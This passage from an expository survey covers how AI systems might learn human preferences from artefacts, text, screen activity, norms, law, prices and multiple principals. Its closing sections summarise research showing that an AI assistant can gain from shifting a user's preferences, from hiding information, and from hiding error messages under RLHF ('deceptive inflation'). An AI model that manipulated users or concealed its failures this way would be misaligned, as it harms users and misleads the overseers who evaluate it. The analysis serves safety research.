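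The researchers' model sums over the paths the visitor might have taken, as the algorithm for Alice's room does. It assumes that people take efficient paths and are equally likely to drop crumbs at any point along them. Suppose every efficient path to goal A is 5 squares long and passes the crumbs, while every efficient path to goal C is 10 squares long and half of them pass the crumbs. The probability of finding crumbs there is then 1/5 if the goal was A and ½ × 1/10 = 1/20 if it was C. If no efficient path to goal B passes the crumbs, and A and C were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the goal was A is 0.8.

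The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94. The correlation was only 0.49 for a statistical model based on surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, even though the researchers had fitted that model to the participants' answers. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken, and the doors and goals in their drawings closely matched the first group's ratings. A third group saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. Their judgements correlated less strongly with the model's predictions, at 0.76, probably because the task requires comparing many combinations of paths.

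In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) propose that children can also reason from a conspicuous absence of traces, as the machine did with the clean rug. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews the wider evidence that people see the physical world in social terms. This skill may be less simple than it feels, since vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators but fail to infer from a python's tracks that a python is nearby. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that such inferences require combining knowledge of how others behave with knowledge of how objects behave.

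The participants had a good deal of help from the instructions, which said that someone had been in the room and had walked directly to one of three goals. In a real house, an observer first has to recognise that something is a trace. The crumbs also showed where the visitor was going but not how much the visitor wanted to get there.

### Why things stay as they are

Suppose a woman moves into a flat with patterned wallpaper, and a machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to her liking it and 0.5 to her disliking it. Being rid of the wallpaper would be worth 2 to her if she dislikes it and −2 if she likes it, and the work of replacing it subtracts 5 in either case. With β = 1, she leaves it up with probability 0.95 if she dislikes it and 0.999 if she likes it, so seeing it still up raises the machine's probability that she likes it only to 0.51. If the same values apply to a postcard on the fridge,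 which takes no effort to remove, seeing it still there raises the probability that she likes it to 0.88.

Things that are easy to change are therefore better evidence, and things that would decay without effort are better still. The patient's garden would fill with weeds if she stopped tending it, so a neat garden shows that she, or someone she pays, keeps choosing to look after it.

Neglect is harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess shows that tidying was not worth an hour of Bob's time, but he may hardly mind using an hour of a robot's time. A machine that took the mess as Bob's ideal would preserve it. If it instead estimated separately how much he values a tidy room and how much he minds the time spent tidying, it would offer to tidy up.

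The person a machine serves may not have made her surroundings. A previous tenant may have chosen the wallpaper, and a whole family may fill the kitchen cupboards. Both algorithms treat a room as the work of one person. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people who have different tasks but share some rules, such as not breaking vases. A rule kept by many people with different aims would then be stronger evidence than one person's habit. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the air but didn't put it there, so the method would never infer that they want it.

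### What people have written

Text is the largest collection of artefacts available to a machine. Reviews, complaints, advice columns and novels describe what people want and why they regret some of their choices. A language model that learns to predict such text also learns much about common preferences, which is probably how GPT-5.5 guessed so many of the household preferences in Xu and colleagues' test.

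*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a limit of this knowledge. Its method trains a language model without human labels by drawing on concepts the model already has, such as the quality of a poem. The researchers tested the method on the preferences of an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. It failed, as they intended, because what people in general have written about good poems cannot reveal one reader's private taste.

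People's preferences also vary more than a language model's answers may suggest. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 language models with people surveyed in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People within each country differed widely, but the models mostly gave answers that favoured secular values and self-expression. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. The comparison doesn't show how much of this pattern comes from the text the models were first trained on and how much from developers' later training.

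Even a perfect summary of the text would be a biased record of what people want, because some people write far more than others and many authors are long dead. Writers also dwell on what is unusual. Few people write that they want their vase kept intact, so text has some of the same gaps as spoken orders.

### Learning about one person from a screen

A machine needs traces of a person's own activity to learn that person's tastes. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues at Microsoft, described Bayesian models that used people's actions, queries and background to infer what help they needed with software. The project's prototypes were the basis for the Office Assistant in Office '97, best known for its animated paperclip. The Lumière models could track only events that their designers had listed in advance.

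*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes in anything on the screen and uses a language model to turn it into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. The program looks up related statements when new material arrives and revises them. It generated a statement from screenshots of one author at work that he periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After he sent a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the program changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the score to 10.

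Eighteen people ran the program on their last 200 emails and checked a sample of its statements. They judged 76 per cent correct, including every statement with a confidence of 10. Shaikh and colleagues calculated a Brier score of 0.17. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Giving every statement a confidence of 76 per cent would have scored about 0.18, which is only slightly worse. In a second study, the program watched five people's screens for five days. It was right 79 per cent of the time but scored 0.28, which is worse than giving every statement even odds (0.25). Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer for an assistant than too much, but a machine could not yet use its confidence scores as probabilities to decide when to ask.

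Many of the statements were also plain facts, such as where someone worked, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the program infers preferences. Some concerned preferences, and these could be useful. One participant enjoyed planning trips, so the assistant that was built on the program offered a few ideas for the honeymoon schedule instead of a complete plan. The worst mistake came from an artefact someone else had made. The program read a phishing email and inferred with fair confidence that the recipient was interested in its subject.

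In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant called Coco that uses the same kind of statements and also learns when its help is welcome. Coco treats the timing of a suggestion as right if the user accepts it and wrong if she dismisses it. It also looks back for moments when she got stuck or repeated the same operation, because a program that learned only from rejections would learn to stop offering help. After a week on one author's computer, it had learned to offer help with filling gaps in a draft, but not while the author was working in material already checked.

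Ten people used Coco for a week. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were welcome with the share of needs it caught, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The researchers could count a missed need only when someone asked for help, so the true scores are probably lower. All ten used the adaptive version, so the study can't separate the effect of Coco's learning from changes in how people used it. In a test with simulated users, adaptation brought a similar improvement, but the best-scoring version offered help in about 25 per cent of the cases where nobody wanted it, up from 5 per cent.

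### The price of being read

The more such a program observes, the more useful it becomes, and the more harm a leak or a prying employer could do. For the screen study, Shaikh and colleagues recruited only acquaintances, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one participant said they would never have installed the program if it had come from a stranger. Two of the five sometimes forgot that the program was monitoring them, and participants began to volunteer more data once they found the suggestions useful. They may have valued the help more than their privacy, or they may only have stopped thinking about the risk.

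The program uses what people have shared before to try to infer what they would want kept out of its records. Participants in the email study objected to 7 of the 180 statements they reviewed. In the screen study, the program recorded sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people, although discussing a topic with someone does not give the program permission to record it. The program applies this check after it has read the material, so the check limits only what it records.

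Both teams want these programs to run on the user's own computer, and Shao and colleagues showed that a single powerful graphics card is enough. Both teams also want users to be able to inspect, correct and erase what the program has learned. These measures protect the user better than they protect anyone else. One participant in the email study was surprised to find friends mentioned by name, and those friends had never agreed to take part.

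## Norms, laws, markets and other social structures

Social structures such as norms, laws and prices come last in Russell's list of evidence. They come from the conduct of many people, so a machine can learn things from them that no single person's behaviour would reveal. For example, a machine that watched one driver for a year could not tell whether she keeps to the left out of taste, habit or fear of a collision. If it watched a whole town and saw how people react to a driver who keeps to the right, it could work out that keeping left is a norm, which is a rule of conduct that a group enforces and expects its members to follow.

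### Rules that seem pointless

Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows, used nine of them and shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep the finished arrows warm. A machine that inferred their goal from their behaviour might keep the steps that make an arrow fly straight and drop the rest. But one man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

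In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use this case to introduce "silly rules", which nobody else gains from directly when a person obeys them. These rules can still mean a great deal to the people who keep them. To explain why groups have them, the researchers simulated groups of 100 members, some of whom always punish a breach while the rest never do. In each interaction, a possible offender faces a victim and a bystander, and obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the offender obeys an important rule and loses 1 otherwise, but neither gains nor loses if the rule is silly. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, which members must learn by watching bystanders.

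Suppose 60 per cent of a group are punishers, and a new member starts with a weak belief to that effect, equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. There is a 40 per cent chance that the first bystander she meets does not punish, in which case her estimate falls to 1.2/3 = 0.4 and she has reason to think about leaving. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, she sees ten bystanders for every important case. The chance that her estimate is below one half after those ten is only 17 per cent.

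In the simulations with these beliefs, about three quarters of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, so that staying was a mistake, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Both benefits depend on silly rules being easy to enforce, and when members already knew how many punishers there were, the rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

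A newcomer can therefore learn from the way people treat a breach of the dress code whether they are likely to punish a broken promise. The model assumes that the same people punish both, but someone who is strict about dress may ignore fraud. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe two mistakes that a machine could make if it did not distinguish important rules from silly ones. It might expect speeding rules to vary from place to place as freely as dress codes do. In an emergency, when nobody could keep every rule, it might break important rules as readily as silly ones.

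### Inferring a rule from the people who follow it

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe how a newcomer can learn rules without seeing anyone punished. The newcomer assumes that everyone else pursues their own rewards within one shared set of rules. If several people pass up something they would normally want, a shared rule is a likely explanation.

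Suppose an apple on a neighbour's land is worth 1 to anyone who takes it, and that breaking a rule against taking it would subtract 3 from that value. By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a passer-by leaves the apple alone with probability 27 per cent if there is no rule and 88 per cent if there is one. A newcomer who initially gave the rule a 5 per cent chance of existing would raise that estimate to 15 per cent after seeing one person leave the apple, and to 65 per cent after seeing three people do so. To combine the three observations, the newcomer must assume that the same rule applies to all three people, since otherwise each of them might just dislike apples.

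In the experiments, four simulated agents shared an orchard beside a river, and the apples grew more slowly as the river became dirtier. Three of the agents followed five rules, and the fourth tried to infer them from 68 possible rules. After 300 steps it had found 83 per cent of the rules the others followed, whereas methods that learn habits from punishment need millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules it was at least 95 per cent sure of were real. For example, the agent that cleaned the river kept it fairly clean, so the fourth agent never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. It concluded that moving was forbidden at those times.

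Duties were harder to learn than prohibitions. Everybody demonstrates a prohibition all the time, but a given duty applies only to some people on certain occasions. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it, and the newcomer often concluded there was no such rule. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones, prohibitions survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its duties even when agents lived for 600.

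Language models have difficulty telling a group's norms from its members' personal habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a model to a group of models discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word, and its members withheld their answers from a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers that only kept a record of earlier discussions hardly ever learned the rule. They did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited their messages to follow it.

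The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the rule. When answers were limited to 200 words and the quirks were long, such as a sonnet before each answer, most newcomers kept copying them and ran out of space. With the strongest model as the added component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children in similar experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. If the newcomers had assumed that the rule was shared, they could have concluded that the sonnet was not a rule when a member left it out and the others still shared their answers.

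### Contracts and the law

A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that her contract does not mention, because she expects her employer, other possible employers and perhaps a court to blame her if she breaks it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. The robot in the previous section instead avoided a vase because the vase's survival suggested that somebody had been careful with it.

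Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. The people who write them cannot foresee every case, working out more cases takes effort, and some aims cannot be expressed in a form that anyone can check. People manage with incomplete contracts because norms and courts fill the gaps. A machine would need the same help, so it would have to predict which acts the community would treat as wrong and assign them negative reward. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" would not be enough. Suppose a robot carrying boxes has a vase in its path. Breaking the vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, unless the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. *Societal Alignment Frameworks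 Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which nobody could define the right reward for every possible request and answer.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard predicting a community's reaction as a different task from learning preferences, because the reaction emerges from interactions among many people. A machine that watched workers avoid vases, for example, might conclude that they liked vases when they were only trying to avoid blame.

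Court decisions are a large written record of what people did in particular situations and whether the court found it acceptable. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposes training machines on this record, and especially on legal standards such as "reasonable", which judges have applied to many cases that no legislator listed. One example is the fiduciary duty of an investment adviser, who has to put the client's interests first even in situations their contract does not cover. By default, any profit the adviser makes from the relationship belongs to the client, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding an opportunity and has a reason to disclose it and ask for consent. A machine of Russell's kind would not need this incentive, but it could learn from the law when a person expects to be told or asked.

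Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey three uses of law. Machines could obey the law, borrow its methods of interpretation, or copy its structures, such as the rules on what an agent may do for a client. Legal methods of interpretation would help a machine that is told to "respect privacy" and then asked to unmask anonymous accounts. It could look at how similar cases were decided and consider the purpose of the instruction.

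Law can be treated as a lower bound on good conduct, because it covers only a small part of what a community values. An act's legality is therefore weak evidence that anybody wants it. The text of a law can also be stricter than people want, since legislators expect only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that kept to the speed limit while taking someone to hospital in an emergency would obey the written law but depart from the practice the public accepts. A machine should therefore learn from what police and courts excuse as well as from the statutes.

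Inheritance law is closer than most law to a direct statement of preferences. In many countries, legislators wrote the rules for people who die without a will partly to match what most such people would have wanted. A machine could use these rules as its prior about the wishes of someone it knows nothing about, and set them aside for anyone who has made a will.

### What prices reveal

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without knowing which happened. No planner could collect what each manufacturer knows about its own needs and substitutes, but the price summarises enough of it for them to adjust to one another.

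A price also contains information about preferences, though only about small changes. Someone who can buy as much of a good as she likes stops when

value to her of one more unit = λ × price,

where λ is what an extra pound is worth to her. Water is cheap because most people already have plenty, not because they could do without it.

Paying the same price indicates a stronger preference in a poor person than in a rich one, because λ, the utility of an extra pound, is larger for the poor. Suppose an extra pound is worth 0.001 units of utility to a rich patient and 0.01 to a poor one, and that one course of a scarce treatment is for sale. The treatment is worth 1 unit to the rich patient, who will pay up to £1,000, and 5 units to the poor patient, who will pay up to £500, so the rich patient gets it. A machine that took the bids as measures of need would conclude that the rich patient needs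 the treatment twice as much, when the poor patient needs it five times as much.

Economists have a general version of this result. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, perfect markets maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which people who start with little get little weight. If society redistributed wealth first, the same markets would produce a different outcome and different prices. A machine could correct for this if it knew λ for each person, but it would have to compare what a pound is worth to different people, and it could not learn this from their purchases. Many things people care about, such as fair treatment or looking after their own children, have no full market price.

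### Power, accident and exclusion

Institutions do not give everyone's preferences equal weight. Legislatures that excluded women passed laws that governed women, and laws permitting slavery reflected what slave owners wanted. Russell notes that culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to suit existing power structures. Other rules arise by accident. When Oldenburg and Tan started a group with no rules, its members came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

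A norm can even persist when most people privately reject it. In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A machine that inferred these men's preferences from the norm would have been wrong about most of them.

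Nay accepts that law partly reflects political power, but argues that it is still the most legitimate source available. Surveys, paid raters and AI developers have no comparable authority to settle disagreements for everyone. This is a good argument against relying on a company's own principles, but it doesn't show that law accurately reflects what people want, since even a fair election can produce a law that most people dislike.

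Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed machine must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest international human rights as a possible standard for such cases. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. A machine that chose which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, but one that never resisted would help entrench the injustice.

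An unjust institution is still useful evidence of people's preferences to a machine that knows how the institution works. Suppose a village enforces a dress code, and a machine thinks it equally likely that most villagers approve or disapprove of it. If villagers can vote on their rules, the code might survive with probability 0.9 if most approve and 0.1 if most disapprove. Its survival then raises the machine's probability that most approve from 0.5 to 0.9. If a few families control the jobs and punish dissent, the probability that the code survives when most disapprove might instead be 0.8, and its survival raises the machine's probability only to 0.53. To make this correction, the machine must know who had power and who could object, but the people an institution excludes usually leave the fewest records.

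### Norms for a role instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that machines should aim to follow norms in their own right, rather than treat them only as evidence of what people prefer. In their view, a ranking of outcomes leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and people with incomparable values may have no complete ranking. They propose that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as tutor or general assistant, and that everyone the role affects should take part in agreeing on those standards.

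A student who asks a tutor to write her essay may really want it written. The tutor's job is to help her learn, so it declines without needing to estimate θ. Role norms also limit what a machine may do to third parties, without requiring it to calculate whether the user's gain outweighs their loss.

Defenders of preferences can reply that people need some basis for agreeing on one norm over another. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people should compare rules by how well each would satisfy everyone's preferences if it were generally followed. On this view, the tutor's norm is good because students and their future employers are better off with it, and whoever writes or revises it has to learn about people's preferences. Defenders can also point out that preferences, as Russell uses the term, rank whole futures. A future in which a machine deceives a woman for her own good differs from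 one in which it does not, so she can prefer honesty as well as good results. This answers the charge that preferences leave out how people are treated, but it makes preferences harder to infer, because few of her choices would reveal one so specific.

Norms also don't cover every new situation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating a rule as the stored result of a bargain that the affected people would have reached. A machine normally follows the rule to save effort. When circumstances change, it works out the bargain again, so it may ignore an "emergency vehicles only" sign once the emergency is over. Working out what people would agree to requires knowing what they want, so on this account a machine with role norms would still have to learn preferences, though less often.

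OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude already set norms for a role. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a document that favours judgement over fixed rules, as Anthropic's does, should in principle work better when society changes. Companies write these documents without the agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has little say in the process.

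### One machine and many people

In the two-player assistance game, the person has no reason to mislead the machine because both have the same reward function. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a machine that serves several people with different reward functions. The machine tries to maximise some combination of these functions, such as their sum, while each person cares only about her own.

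Suppose Ann wants a shared flat at 18 degrees, Ben wants it at 22, and the machine sets the average of what they say. If both are honest, it sets 20. If Ben says 26 instead, it sets 22, the temperature he wants. If Ann then says 14, the machine sets 20 again, but it has inferred the wrong preferred temperature for both of them.

People can also mislead a machine through their actions. Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people who each showed a machine a route across a grid. The machine applied maximum-entropy IRL to both routes together. When the two people's preferences were similar, the second person did best by showing her favourite route, but when their preferences conflicted, she did better by showing a different one that offset the first person's influence on the machine.

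Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no design can eliminate this problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to cases in which people care much more about what the machine does later than about the demonstrations themselves. If the machine's method involves no chance, every person can have a best way to act regardless of what the others do only when there are two possible outcomes or when one person decides. Methods that use chance can do slightly more, such as picking a person at random and doing what she wants.

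The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences at all, but each flatmate has one ideal temperature and wants the room as close to it as possible. So if a third flatmate wants 20 degrees and the machine sets the middle of the three requests, Ben gains nothing by saying 26, because 20 is still in the middle. Preferences about films or holidays rarely have this structure.

A system can also discourage lying by making people give up something they value to do it. Suppose three friends take turns choosing dinner for the group. A machine then picks the dish for a party, treating each friend's most frequent choice as her favourite. One friend values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. To pass pasta off as her favourite, she has to choose it in at least half of her turns, and she loses 0.1 each time. The party is worth at most 0.5 to her, so if she has more than ten turns, she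 loses more by lying than she could gain. But if the machine also used what it learned to choose the next hundred dinners, lying could be worthwhile again.

Another remedy is to charge each person for the loss that her influence imposes on the others. With suitable payments, each person does best by being honest about her preferences. But the same payment is a greater sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one, so wealth affects the result again.

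Even if everyone is honest, a machine may not learn enough to choose well. Suppose two of the friends value curry at 0.51 and pasta at 0.49, while the third values curry at 0 and pasta at 1. A machine that counts favourites serves curry, worth 1.02 in total, instead of pasta, worth 1.98, and repeats the loss at every dinner. Fickinger and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a single person who always picks her favourite. They also describe a method that never carries out the same choice twice for the same person, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices. The best possible total is then at most a multiple of what the machine achieves, and with M options that multiple grows roughly as √(M log M).

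Even when everyone's full ranking is known, majority voting may not produce a consistent group ranking. If one friend ranks curry above pasta above soup, another pasta above soup above curry, and a third soup above curry above pasta, then every dish loses to some other dish by two votes to one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

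A machine can avoid Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but it needs a common scale to compare them. Doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change her behaviour, but it doubles her influence when the machine adds up everyone's rewards. Fickinger and colleagues fix the scale by making each person's values add up to 1. This gives someone who cares about only one option more influence over that option than someone who likes several. Another scale could favour a different option, and people's behaviour doesn't show which scale is right.

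A sum of people's preferences also includes some that many people think should not count. Russell mentions the preferences of evil people and the wish to be better off than one's neighbours. Harsanyi would have left out sadism, envy and malice. A machine might learn from behaviour who holds such preferences, but people have to decide whether to exclude them.

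## Preferences that change, and machines that alter the evidence

Behaviour doesn't show how much weight one person's preferences should get against another's. A similar problem arises within a single life, because people want different things at different times. Most methods for learning preferences give each person one fixed preference parameter θ and assume that the machine observes the evidence without altering it. But a machine that advises people every day can change what they want, as well as what they see and therefore what they choose.

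### Which self to serve

Russell asks whether a machine helping someone in 2022 should serve her preferences at that time, her preferences in 2035, or some average over time. He finds it hard to explain how a change of preferences could be rational, since it makes a person's future self less likely to do what she now wants. Yet people need such changes, because newborn babies have nothing like an adult's preferences. Russell suspects that people acquire some of their preferences by a process like inverse reinforcement learning, in which they infer the preferences that would explain what others do and then adopt them. He wants machines to leave out the last step, so that a machine can fetch someone coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

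In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares a person's past, present and future selves to a group that has to make a joint decision. For each option, the person considers the selves who would exist if she took it, and takes a weighted average of how much each would value it.

Suppose a patient can stay at home or move into a hospital where she would live longer. Today she values home at 8 and the hospital at 4. She expects to get used to the hospital, and her later self would value it at 9. At home her values would stay the same. If she gives her later values weight w and her current values weight 1 − w, the hospital is worth 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w, which is more than 8 only if w is above 0.8. Pettigrew argues that rationality permits many different weightings, so two patients with these numbers could reasonably choose differently.

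A machine might estimate how well patients adapt by observing others who moved into the hospital. It would still need w and a common scale for the patient's two selves, as it does for two people. If the machine chose w, it would be making a decision about her life that she could have made herself. Her later satisfaction wouldn't show that the machine chose well, because the move itself produced the self who is satisfied.

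### When the machine can change the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study machines whose actions can change θ. In their model θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate them. In the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. He rates each step as follows:

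| | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the machine maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time. Leaving him alone yields 20 over two steps and 30 over three. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps and 100 over three. A machine that plans more than two steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he hates the idea at the start. Carroll and colleagues consider this objective the closest match to recommendation systems that learn from clicks over long periods.

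They compare it with seven other objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Rewards turning him into someone who gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Makes changing him worthwhile even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
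| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the machine | Cannot help him improve on that path, and may still push him off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the machine must not alter how he develops | Often leaves the machine almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring the future | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designers select | Requires a value judgement, and may still push him away from that self |
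| Unambiguous benefit | All his possible selves', each of which must find the machine at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can fail, even though it gives the machine nothing to gain by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while his later self rates every step at −10.

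Designers also cannot remove the incentive just by limiting how far ahead the machine plans. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion, but it also makes the machine ignore long-term harm. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention today and loses the reader's trust later, so only a machine that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an app can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she has more energy. All her ratings match Bob's, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, which no formula that uses only these ratings can do.

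Extra information could distinguish the two cases, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the changes in their own preferences. Diana might say, even while tired, that she would like to become someone who exercises. This seems the most promising solution, although it gives the self who answers first a veto over the others. Carroll and colleagues base their cautious optimism instead on the fact that people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, without any theory of which self's wishes should count.

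### An ideal assistant that hides things

A machine can also influence a person's behaviour while θ stays fixed, by controlling what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether a machine that fully shares the person's goal would ever do this. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world but given the person more information.

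The ideal machine often reveals more than it has to. In one example, it installs software, with a 50 per cent chance of success, on a computer that keeps no record of errors. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the machine turns on error recording before the installation, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average rises to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that a machine with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes in an optimal solution.

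Private information can lead a machine to hide things, as well as to bypass its off switch. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of four versions of a program. Only one works on her computer, and only the machine knows which. If the machine can't speak but can remove items from the list, it should remove the other three. Her chance of picking the right version rises from 25 to 100 per cent, even if she takes the list at face value. If she also knows the machine's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. The machine doesn't need to interfere if it can tell her which version works. The proof assumes that messages take no effort and that she understands them, which is not always true in practice.

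A machine might also interfere to learn θ. Suppose it will later book computers for someone and needs to learn whether she prefers graphics chips or general-purpose ones, but both computers available today have general-purpose chips. The machine could falsify her options by making one computer look as if it has graphics chips, so that her choice reveals her preference. It has an incentive to do this only if she picks whatever looks best to her now. An ideal player could use her choice between the real options as a code for her preference, but no real person would do that without a prior agreement. The incentive also disappears if she and the machine can communicate freely with each other.

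The remaining reason to interfere is human error. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives both values, while a summary shows only which setting is better, so she treats that setting as worth its average, 4. With β = 1, she picks it 98 per cent of the time after reading the summary, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she often errs when the difference is only 1, which lowers her average to 3.86. The machine should therefore show her the summary.

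The advantage is small and depends on the error model. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives 2.39 for the summary and 2.60 for the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any β there is some game in which hiding information helps, but not that it helps in most games.

They also simulated a choice among five products in which the person and the machine had different information about the products, and the machine could hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the machine did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding four left too much of her information unused.

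Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users rarely know that policy, so they could not easily tell filtering that helps them from filtering that serves someone else.

### Feedback from people who see part of the work

Chatbot training doesn't usually solve an assistance game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluators may see only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case, assuming that training works perfectly and the data are unlimited. Their results therefore concern the training objective, not the behaviour of any particular model.

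In their example, a machine installs one program, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a second. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The machine can also hide the error message, which subtracts a further r if the installation fails. When the log contains nothing about the second program, the evaluator gives probability p to a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes that the machine stopped after the first program. An empty log therefore looks worth 1 − p(5 + r) to her, while an openly reported failure is worth −4. Hiding failures earns better feedback whenever

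p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of a cover-up before training favoured honesty.

More suspicion does not solve the problem. Suppose p = 0.9, r = 1 and the second installation succeeds only one time in ten. The machine should stop after the first program, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves an empty log, and the suspicious evaluator values that at 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, less than an open failure. Training therefore favours trying the second installation openly, which is worth −2.5 on average.

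Lang and colleagues call these two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, a machine gets better feedback by making its work look better than it is. In overjustification, a machine sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that she worked last week and leaves no time to plan the coming week. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and no truly optimal policy looks as good to the evaluator as the policy chosen for looking best, then the chosen policy must have at least one of these faults.

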